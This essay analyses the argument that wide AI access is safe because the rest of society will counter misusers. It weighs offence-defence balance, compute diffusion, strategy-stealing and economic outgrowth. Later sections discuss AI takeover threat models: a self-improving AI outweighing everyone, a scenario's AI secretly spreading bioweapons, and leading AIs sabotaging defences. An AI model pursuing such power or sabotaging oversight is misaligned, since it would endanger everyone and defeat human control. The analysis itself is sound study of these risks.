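# Collective response as a safeguard against the misuse of technology and AI

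## The argument and what it assumes

The counter-action argument is the claim that a powerful technology can safely spread to almost everyone, because the rest of society would check anyone who used it to harm others. Since 2015, several leaders of the largest AI companies have used this argument, mostly to defend wide public access to AI against critics who want tighter control of the most capable systems.

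AI developers differ in how much access they give to their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell access through websites and programming interfaces, which, as Time explained in 2024, lets them monitor customers and bar those who cause harm. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter such "open-weight" models. They are often called "open source" too, though critics object that Llama's terms of use do not meet that definition. The counter-action argument matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw access if the argument turns out to be wrong.

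Misuse means deliberately using a technology to harm others, whether the user is a person, a group, a company or a state. The term excludes accidents and AI systems that escape everyone's control, though the argument's proponents often switch between these cases and misuse without saying so.

### What its proponents have said

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company that planned to share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether a "Dr. Evil" could use that work to gain power. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that most humans are good and that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He contrasted this with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, which nothing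 could counteract if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reprinted the exchange that month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post criticizing OpenAI's plan.

Musk told Levy more briefly that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a biography of Musk that traces the idea to a dinner conversation. The founders preferred a large number of independent systems to a few under corporate control, because they expected good bots to combine against bad ones, as people combine against evil actors. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence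 with a different ending, "as is possible safely". The word "safely" leaves room for withholding something, and it does not appear in the statement now on OpenAI's site.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, trusted institutions to prevent the misuse of AI. An Axios interviewer asked him about a trading program that maximises its returns by buying food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has "a lot of checks and balances" to keep evil from gaining infinite power, and that rules and laws would restrain AI as they already restrain companies. A Gizmodo writer who reprinted this reply pointed out that the United States was dismantling regulators of this kind. LeCun told the journalist Billy Perrigo that "it's my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter systems taking down the bad ones as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and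 armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that American police mostly keep their legal monopoly although many people have access to very powerful weapons.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the argument in terms of computing power, or "compute", in a letter that accompanied new Llama models in July 2024. He thought open scrutiny would reduce unintentional harm. On deliberate harm, he argued in a passage quoted by Time that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". The reasoning is that the same model does more for an owner who can run more copies of it or run it for longer.

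Altman sounded more tentative in November 2025. Onstage in San Francisco, he said that AI could go really wrong, then added, "My hope is that there's way more good AI that can counteract the bad," as Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* reported.

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026. He makes a balance of power the foundation of safety, and argues partly through thought experiments about superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could probably break into almost any technical system. If everyone had one, he expects those systems would become more secure than they are today, because people would use it to harden and update them. Against crime and terrorism he relies on the police and the military,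 who already have more weapons and more means of gathering intelligence than private citizens. He says they will also have more compute, and so draw "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and sometimes better models too.

Zuckerberg has a business reason to like this conclusion. Meta announced new open-weight releases along with the essay, including a model named Muse Glimmer, as Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fortune (2026) saw this as a possible attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also loses less than its rivals by giving models away, since Zuckerberg says its business does not rely on selling access to them (Fortune, 2025). He pointed out in his 2024 letter that the rivals have the opposite interest. The motives on both sides are a reason to examine the reasoning closely, but they do not show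 whether it is sound.

### Countermeasures and when they act

A countermeasure is any step by others that prevents, detects, blocks or punishes a harmful use, or repairs the damage. For this argument, the most useful way to sort countermeasures is by when they happen.

| When it acts | Arson | A computer attack | A deliberately spread disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harm | Build with materials that resist fire | Repair the flaw in the software | Control dangerous materials; vaccinate |
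| During the harm | Sound the alarm; put out the fire | Detect the intruder; disconnect the machine | Test for infection; isolate the sick |
| After the harm | Rebuild; jail the arsonist | Restore the backups; prosecute | Care for survivors; prosecute |

Rebuilding and prosecution come too late to protect the first victim, but they may protect later ones through deterrence, which prevents an act by making the actor expect failure or punishment. Deterrence works on people who fear prison and expect to be caught, but it does little against someone who intends to die in the attack or is confident of staying anonymous. Resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover when prevention fails, depends on advance preparation, such as backups and spare hospital beds.

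### Four premises

None of the proponents sets the argument out step by step. To get from the goodness of most people to the safety of wide access, they need something like the following:

1. Everyone else together is stronger than the harmful actor.
2. They can turn that strength into protection.
3. Their response comes before the harm is unacceptable or irreversible.
4. Enough people and governments act.

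Zuckerberg's point about compute supports the claim about strength, which looks hard to deny when the harmful actor is a lone criminal but is less obvious when it is a state. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that the most authoritarian governments would probably repurpose models like Llama to keep themselves in power. He added that AI-powered attacks endanger countries with young institutions and few resources far more than rich ones. Humanity's combined strength would not help those countries unless it reached them.

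Whether strength becomes protection depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of causing a harm compared with the cost of preventing it. If an attack costs $1,000 to carry out and $1 million to guard against, an attacker with $1,000 beats defenders with $100,000. Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example favours his argument because the two costs may be similar there, since the same search can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or for the program's owner to repair. Disease could well be different. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, a short explainer, gives the example that infecting people might be intrinsically much easier than curing them. Its other objection is that nobody yet knows how to make the defensive AI reliably good.

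Andrea Miotti, the director of the AI safety group Control AI, described the same asymmetry to Time as a matter of luck, since an attacker has to succeed only once and the defenders have to succeed every time. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. How much this matters depends on the harm one success does, and a bank, for example, can survive one.

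Miotti also argued that a virus can spread and kill in days, while a treatment can take years to reach people. Alexander's argument in Slate Star Codex also depended on time. He wrote that if AI improves slowly, there will probably be many systems of roughly equal ability, which people can adjust until they cooperate. He thought OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. If AI instead went from modest to far beyond human ability within weeks, spreading it widely would achieve little, because nobody would have time to set one system against another. He thought a government would probably move against anyone who reached even a quarter of its own power, so a would-be conqueror would have to overtake the government before officials noticed.

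Bill Hibbard answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard expected early human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and he thought such a sudden rise unlikely. He argued that a secret system would be hard to hide because of the resources it used and its dealings with the outside world, and that governments could find and stop it. This is a good reply as long as dangerous systems stay expensive to run. Alexander mainly feared an AI that nobody controls, not misuse, but their disagreement about warning time also applies to misuse.

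Altman's remark that most humans are good only partly supports the premise that enough of them act, because good people often do nothing. Protection costs money, and people sometimes die providing it. Each government or company does best if the others provide it, so each is tempted to free-ride.

The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same harm. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. That figure isn't a reliable estimate, because the premises are not really independent. For example, very strong defenders can sometimes start late and still succeed. The premises may hold for one kind of harm and fail for another, so someone can consistently accept the argument for bank fraud and reject it for engineered diseases.

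LeCun's supporting argument is that attackers depend on other people. Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried About Open Source* reports him saying that terrorists using open-source AI would need 2,000 GPUs (the processors that run large AI models) somewhere nobody could detect them, along with enough money and talent. If he is right, attackers have to buy, hire and recruit, and each step gives somebody a chance to refuse or call the police. That would limit what attackers can do alone and allow others to respond while they are still preparing. The argument is weakest on talent, because an AI that supplies the expertise replaces a person who might have refused.

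### Stopping the actor and preventing the harm

In a town where the police always catch arsonists, but only after the house has burned, residents cannot say that their houses are safe. If ten people each want to burn a house in a year, ten houses burn unless the prospect of arrest deters some of them.

The counter-action argument can be read as a stronger claim, that counter-action prevents serious harm, or a weaker one, that others eventually stop the harmful actor, though serious harm may come first. Proponents rarely say which they mean. Musk seems to have meant the stronger claim when he told the startup incubator Y Combinator that an "evil dictator A.I." would be powerless against people who were collectively the AI, as Carmichael reported in *Elon Musk*. Zuckerberg also seems to mean the stronger claim when he predicts that every technical system will become more secure. Altman's word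 "contain" fits either reading.

LeCun's assurance about infinite power rules out little, since an attacker could kill a great many people and still fall far short of it. His comparison with guns also fits the weaker claim best, because people die in shootings even though American police can outgun almost any single shooter. LeCun went on to tell Perrigo that he considered guns a much bigger danger to North Americans' lives than AI.

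The weaker claim is enough to justify wide access for some harms. A bank can refund a stolen payment, and a company with good backups can restore its files. But the weaker claim is not enough when the harm is mass death. Anyone who defends the open release of a model that could help someone cause the worst harms therefore needs the stronger claim, or at least evidence that the damage stays small until the response takes effect.

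### A forecast or a task

Zuckerberg's 2026 essay partly presents the defenders' superiority as something that society has to secure. He describes a general pattern in which "society ensures" that the defenders always have more power and resources than the people they guard against. That is closer to a duty than a prediction, though the essay also makes predictions, such as one about more secure systems.

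The difference affects what could count against Zuckerberg. If someone used a widely available model to cause a catastrophe, a forecast of safety would be false. On the other reading, wide access is safe provided that society keeps the defenders ahead, so a catastrophe would mean that society had failed to do so. This conditional claim is easier to defend but supports less, since it gives no reason to release a model until somebody has shown that the defenders are ahead. Zuckerberg does not seem to think their lead is automatic. In the Meta essay he proposes ways to help the government harden critical systems, says that strategy should change if harmful biological examples begin to emerge, and concedes that a self-improving AI could conceivably outweigh everyone else combined.

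### Arguments that resemble it

Zuckerberg also mixes counter-action with the idea that rivals restrain one another. In counter-action, many people join against the one who does harm and succeed because they are stronger together. Rivals pursue their own interests without having to help one another, and they are restrained because they are roughly equal. His example of lawyers in the Meta essay is about rivals. One person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, he writes, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. But a lawsuit has a judge who hears both parties, while the victim of a virus gets no hearing. He also doesn't want equality between police and terrorists, because he needs the police to have more compute than the people they pursue. And two companies can restrain each other while both harm outsiders.

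A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Meta said in 2024 that it aimed to mitigate risks before release. Transformer remarked that undoing such measures in an open model is trivial. A contributor to The Hill added that Meta gives up even the ability to see what people do with the models it releases. A company that runs a model on its own machines may notice someone preparing an attack and close the account. Publishing the weights gives attackers a tool and also removes both of these defenses, which leaves nearly all of the protection to everyone else.

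LeCun sometimes makes a different point, that nobody can keep the "bad guys" from getting the technology, as Benzinga reports. If that is true, restrictions are futile, but access is not necessarily safe.

Altman in 2015 and Zuckerberg in 2026 both compare wide distribution with a single dominant AI. It is easy to agree that a single system nobody could check would be worse, but wide distribution could still do intolerable harm. There are also options in between. Several competing companies can each serve the public through monitored accounts, which spreads the benefits and avoids a monopoly while keeping the power to cut off a user's access. Zuckerberg's answer in the Meta essay is that restricting capabilities leads towards centralisation, and that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This has some force against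 secret models but less against monitored public access, where ordinary people can use the model and the dispute is over whether anyone should be able to cut them off.

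## Whether everyone else is stronger than the harmful actor

Defenders are stronger than a lone criminal mostly because they have more compute or better models. A government or company that leads the world in AI might have both advantages over the defenders.

### More compute from the same model

Suppose a fraudster and a bank download the same open-weight model, but the fraudster can afford to run only one copy while the bank can afford a thousand. The bank can then examine many transactions at once, or have some copies spend days on a problem that the fraudster's copy can work on for only a few minutes. Zuckerberg expects the police to have this advantage over criminals.

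A bank with 1,000 times as much compute as a fraudster has a smaller advantage than that ratio suggests. If the bank runs a thousand copies of a model that can't recognise a new kind of forged invoice, all of them may miss it. The bank also needs most of its computers for ordinary business, while the fraudster can use all of his for fraud. If the bank uses only a thousandth of its compute to catch him, the two are using equal amounts. Humanity likewise uses nearly all of its combined compute for things other than defence.

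### Who reaches a new capability first

Defenders may also have better models than the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the developers who spend most on compute usually reach a new capability first, and why they can stay ahead while it spreads.

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5. Better hardware gives more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues write this as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts the money a developer spends on compute (i) into operations, and f_a converts those operations into the resulting model's performance (p).

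As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Large developers benefit from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they have usually advanced further by the time others match their earlier performance.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1,000 units of compute at today's efficiency, and efficiency rises tenfold every period. A large laboratory can buy 100 units, a medium-sized company 10 and a hobbyist 1. The laboratory reaches the capability after one period, the company after two and the hobbyist after three. By then the laboratory has the equivalent of 100,000 of today's units, still 100 times as much as the hobbyist.

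The laboratory therefore has two periods to prepare before the hobbyist can do any damage. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use such an interval to build defensive tools, for instance by using their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

In practice the gap has tended to widen, because the largest developers kept spending more. According to figures quoted by Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. OpenAI also became more secretive, publishing the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. This makes it harder for smaller developers to get the same improvements in efficiency.

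There are exceptions to the advantage of having more resources. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a rich developer can hardly do better than a poor one. If a harmful skill had a ceiling too, attackers would eventually match the best defensive model, and defenders would have to rely on running more copies of theirs. Some dangerous models may also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, and Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A small group might build one before any large developer looked for the danger. Large developers can also miss dangers in their own models until after the public has access.

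The example also assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, because a developer who publishes a model's weights lets everyone use the model without paying to train it. If the laboratory published its model at once, the hobbyist would have the dangerous capability after one period instead of three. The laboratory would still have more machines to run the model on, but it would have lost its head start.

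Defenders' warning time then depends on how soon somebody publishes a model comparable to the best private ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is now a year old, and the gap in any one dangerous skill may be much longer or shorter than an average over many tests. Zuckerberg's impression is similar. He writes in the Meta essay that competitors copy AI innovations "within months", and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable commercially.

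A head start protects the public only if the leader is on the public's side, because the performance effect helps a leader who intends harm just as much.

### Copying the minority's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general reason to expect a majority to keep its advantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which people control 99% of all resources and an AI with its own aims controls 1%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divided the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much as the AI has, so people would together hold 99% of the total.

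This works only if people can do whatever the AI can do. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount. The name comes from proofs that the second player in certain board games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

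Christiano was writing about an AI that nobody controls, but most of his reasoning also applies to a criminal gang with 1% of the world's resources. If the gang makes money by using AI to trade shares, other people can trade the same way and keep the profits. If it gains by working with people who share its aims, the majority can do that more easily, because more people share the majority's aims.

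Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to use as a default, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail.

Threats are an important exception when it comes to misuse. Suppose the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The 99% can't usefully copy this, because they would be threatening to destroy what is already mostly theirs. Christiano said he could imagine this being a big deal. He also pointed out that an AI that doesn't need living people could threaten them with an engineered plague, though machines are vulnerable too because they depend on complicated infrastructure. A terrorist willing to die in the plague would have some of the same bargaining power.

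A minority can also gain by caring about only one thing. If an AI with 1% of resources spends all of it on gaining influence, and people spend a tenth of their 99%, the contest is between 1 unit and 9.9. Christiano would not be surprised if the AI ended up with about 10% of the influence. The bank whose computers are busy has the same problem. Christiano thought a majority might recover some of the loss, for example by taxing those who save rather than spend. He worried less that a minority would be better coordinated, because he thought people had reasonable ways to pool resources before agreeing how to use them.

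Christiano considered the most important failure to be a failure to align AI, that is, to make it pursue the aims its users intend. If people can build very capable AI but can't align it, building one is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's goals. An attacker misusing AI also needs it to follow orders, so the problem would hinder both attackers and defenders. It would probably hinder defenders more, because someone who only wants destruction can tolerate a much less reliable system than someone trying to protect a hospital.

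In a comment on the post, Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that respects its user's mistaken preferences may do much worse than one that ignores them, especially if hostile AIs exploit the mistakes. Christiano answered that users could give their AI a broad aim, such as acquiring influence they can use later, and let it judge which resources would help. This seems right for making money, but it is less reassuring for defence, where an AI's best plan might include steps that no government would allow without an explanation.

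Christiano also observed that a large majority doesn't have to copy the minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority. That makes the majority stronger than the strategy-stealing assumption implies, as long as its members act. But his conclusion is about influence over the distant future, and people could keep 99% of that influence after an attack that killed millions.

### A small share of compute and a large private gain

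So far the harmful actor has had a small share of the resources that matter. But a leading AI developer that started with a small share of the world's computers could still become stronger than everyone else if it learned to use them much more efficiently.

Zuckerberg's concession about self-improving AI is based on this possibility. In the Meta essay, he imagines an AI that pursues its own goals and learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's compute. If a company or government kept control of such a system, whoever gave it orders would have the same advantage.

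Suppose a laboratory has 5 of the world's 100 units of compute. If it privately becomes 100 times more efficient, its 5 units do the work of 500 while everyone else still has 95, and its share of the total rises from 5% to 84%. A 19-fold gain would have been enough to match everyone else combined. If the others then copy the whole 100-fold gain, their 95 units do the work of 9,500 and the laboratory's share falls back to 5%. A gain of just over fivefold would be enough for them to match the laboratory.

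So the outcome depends on how fast efficiency improves and how far behind the others are. Suppose everyone improves at the same rate, but the others are always three months behind. A laboratory with 5% of the compute stays level with the rest of the world only if efficiency rises 19-fold every three months, or about 2.7-fold a month. If the others are a year behind, 1.3-fold a month is enough.

Past progress was much slower than either. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a three-month lead makes each computer about 26% more effective, and a one-year lead makes it about two and a half times as effective. A laboratory with 5% of the world's compute would need its computers to be 19 times as effective to match everyone else, so everyone else stays stronger unless progress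 becomes far faster than it was in that decade.

Zuckerberg's 100-fold gain is hypothetical, and he doesn't say how likely it is or how long it would stay private. The arithmetic also holds only if an actor with 100 times as much effective compute is 100 times as strong, which is doubtful wherever extra compute brings diminishing returns.

One remedy he discusses is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at around the same time, so that their systems can check one another if some of them are benevolent. He isn't confident that any would be, so he also wants Meta and other companies to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals. This could work if the companies' methods are about equally efficient. It would do little against a large efficiency gain that only one company has, because the others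 in the example would need more than five times as many computers to make up the difference.

### Growth that widens a lead

A leader could also pull away more gradually, by growing faster than everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the analysis as speculative.

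When two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Forethought gives the example of the United States, whose economy is about eight times the size of Britain's. If both double every 30 years, the American economy will still be eight times as large in 300 years, though the gap in dollars will have grown much wider.

The ratio between two countries' outputs does change if growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In Forethought's model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so the larger country always grows faster. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, and after 49 years they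 are 100 and about 2. The larger country's output would reach infinity in year 50, so no real economy could follow the formula to the end, but a country could gain an overwhelming lead well before that.

The lead can also be measured in years. A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives the example of a leader whose output is 50% larger than a rival's. At today's growth of 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the rival's.

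Forethought expects growth to accelerate if AI and robots can do all the work that people do now. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. The argument fails without this acceleration, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and grow faster. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Forethought finds it plausible that one country could reach that share, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative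 to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. The analogy is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a very small share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a coalition would not need such a rise.

No country makes everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its current level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. A government might accept that loss in order to dominate later, or it might avoid the shock by separating its economy gradually.

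Forethought also considers whether the members of a winning coalition would be afraid to start. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. But a single country has less reason to fear this, because its government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

Forethought takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques that American companies had developed. American companies would also want to sell advanced AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If a German factory used American AI to build robots, those robots would be in Germany. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

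Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. It thinks the United States and its allies might make such an effort against authoritarian countries by extending their existing limits on AI chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try this. A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader then claimed most of the energy in the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth.

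A company would find it harder than a country to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and then has nine months to surpass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Its factories and machines would have to double every month. Forethought had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI reaches human level, though it later added that a company might have more advanced AI by then and could grow faster. Forethought calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company would succeed.

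These results concern only the economy. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, or sabotage its AI projects.

### Whether copying keeps up

The laboratory with 5% of compute and the country that outgrows the world both lose their advantage if others copy them soon enough. Copying has been fairly quick so far, but it may not keep pace with research sped up by AI.

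One doubter is an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argued that if a country made progress 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers working at human speed would still need months to take apart its latest product and learn to make their own, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks and spying to decline, because human employees would no longer know the important secrets.

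The post's author replied that copying should speed up too, since an AI that can design something from scratch can more easily design it from clues. But the critic was imagining rivals with only human engineers, while the post's author was imagining rivals whose AI was about six months behind.

The post's author went on to accept that even a six-month lead could be too long. He estimated that with progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, six months might make a millionfold difference in effective compute, which he compared to having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast. A millionfold gain in six months is tenfold a month. At that rate, the laboratory with 5% of the world's computers would need a lead of about six weeks to outweigh everyone else. At the earlier rate for image recognition, a year's lead would not have been nearly enough.

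Whether everyone else is stronger than a harmful actor that leads in AI therefore depends mostly on how fast AI can improve AI. Nobody has good evidence about a millionfold gain in six months, because nothing like it has happened. *AI 2027* gives an account of rapid industrial growth that its author called an extremely unconfident best guess.

The amount of compute would still matter. The same author imagined Israel leading by six months with 5% of the world's compute, then conceded that the example didn't work because the United States would use its far larger stock of computers to catch up quickly. He continued the example by assuming that catching up took six months anyway. The post's author added that a leader would need help from companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with a rival. The critic suggested in reply that a company with superintelligent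 AI could buy ASML, steal its data or hire away its employees.

### Whether everyone else's defences improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences about where they are. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and then kills them within hours. Yet the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, Buterin wrote, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

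He roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Combined, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thought would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. The individual figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place.

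Buterin expected software to favour defenders in the long run, because programmers with good AI could find a program's flaws before releasing it. He wanted people to have their own AI to protect them from manipulation by examining what a more powerful AI tells them. He admitted that a biological war with an advanced AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he thought a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI already in a comfortable position.

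The defences would also have to stay outside the attacker's control. Buterin named three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He regarded the first condition as a choice that governments still have to make, and warned that they could get lazy and all depend on one supplier.

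In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a rival with a friendly superintelligent AI could defeat any particular weapon through careful preparation, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. He expected the leading companies to merge with their competitors, partner with them or crush them. Even if some rivals survived, he thought they probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than three months.

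Tom Davidson, who commented on the exchange, thought that six months might be tolerable because even a superintelligent AI would need years to build large-scale physical infrastructure. This is a fair point about a takeover that depends on factories and robots, but the time needed to build them would offer little protection against a weapon that a small laboratory could make.

Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving an attack and winning a war. France might protect its power grid and computer networks from a hostile superintelligence, but it would still have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies, which it could not do with filters and secure software.

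Other commenters questioned whether the defences would be built. Abram Demski noted that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so they could fail to invent any defence that threatened their plans, or make a poor version of it. Davidson replied that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defences and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI always stays ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

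Most of the exchange is about AI that obeys nobody, and parts of it are less worrying when the harmful actor is human. A government that can order its AI to carry out an attack has largely solved the problem of getting AI to follow orders, and its rivals probably have too. They would then have loyal AIs of their own, which Kokotajlo doubted in his scenario. He also doubted that their AIs would be anywhere near as capable as the attacker's, and that concern is just as serious when the attacker is human. Demski's point about supply is equally serious, because if everyone bought their defences from the leading company and it were the harmful actor, it could sell them products that failed when it attacked.

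Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He concluded that hostility to open-weight models becomes riskier, because sharing the technology helps others to keep up. Kokotajlo agreed. Buterin still favoured slowing down the arrival of superintelligence, and he did not conclude that people should speed up the most advanced AI as long as they publish it.

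He wants sharing to prevent any company or government from becoming dominant, which is a different task from defending against a lone attacker. Publishing a model soon after it is developed shortens the time in which the leading laboratory could be stronger than everyone else. It also gives the hobbyist a dangerous capability sooner and leaves defenders less time to prepare.

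## Whether greater strength prevents harm

Suppose a bank spends 1,000 times as much on security as a robber spends on robbing it. If the bank has 1,000 branches and can't tell which one he will choose, it can spend only as much on each branch as he spends on his target. If stopping a robbery costs ten times as much as attempting one, the robber succeeds. The bank can do better with defences that all the branches share, such as a police car that can reach any of them, provided it arrives before the robber leaves.

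Attacking can take far less effort than defending. In open-source software, volunteers review changes that strangers propose. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while a human expert may need hours or days to check it. An attacker can also hide a new flaw in what looks like a repair. The paper cites research estimating that this attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated defences catch around 62% of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 38% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three will is 76%.

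Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, expect attackers to have an advantage fairly often, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. Almost anyone can make a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, while defenders have to detect deepfakes on many platforms and keep up with new methods. But they think the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

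### Two models of an attack

Suppose an attacker can reach his goal through any one of n systems, and each has an independent probability p of being open to him. He fails only if every system is closed, so his chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An organisation with 1,000 computers, each with a 0.1% chance of being open, has a 63% chance of a breach. Halving the risk for every computer still leaves a 39% chance. To get down to 1%, the organisation has to make each computer about 100 times safer. If it then grows to 10,000 computers, the chance rises to almost 10%.

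Suppose an attacker has to get through k layers of defence, and each layer stops a fraction q of the attempts that reach it. His chance of success is (1 − q)^k. Mediocre defences work well in this model because their effects multiply. If each layer stops only half the attempts, he has a 6% chance of getting through four layers, a 3% chance of getting through five, and a 0.1% chance of getting through ten.

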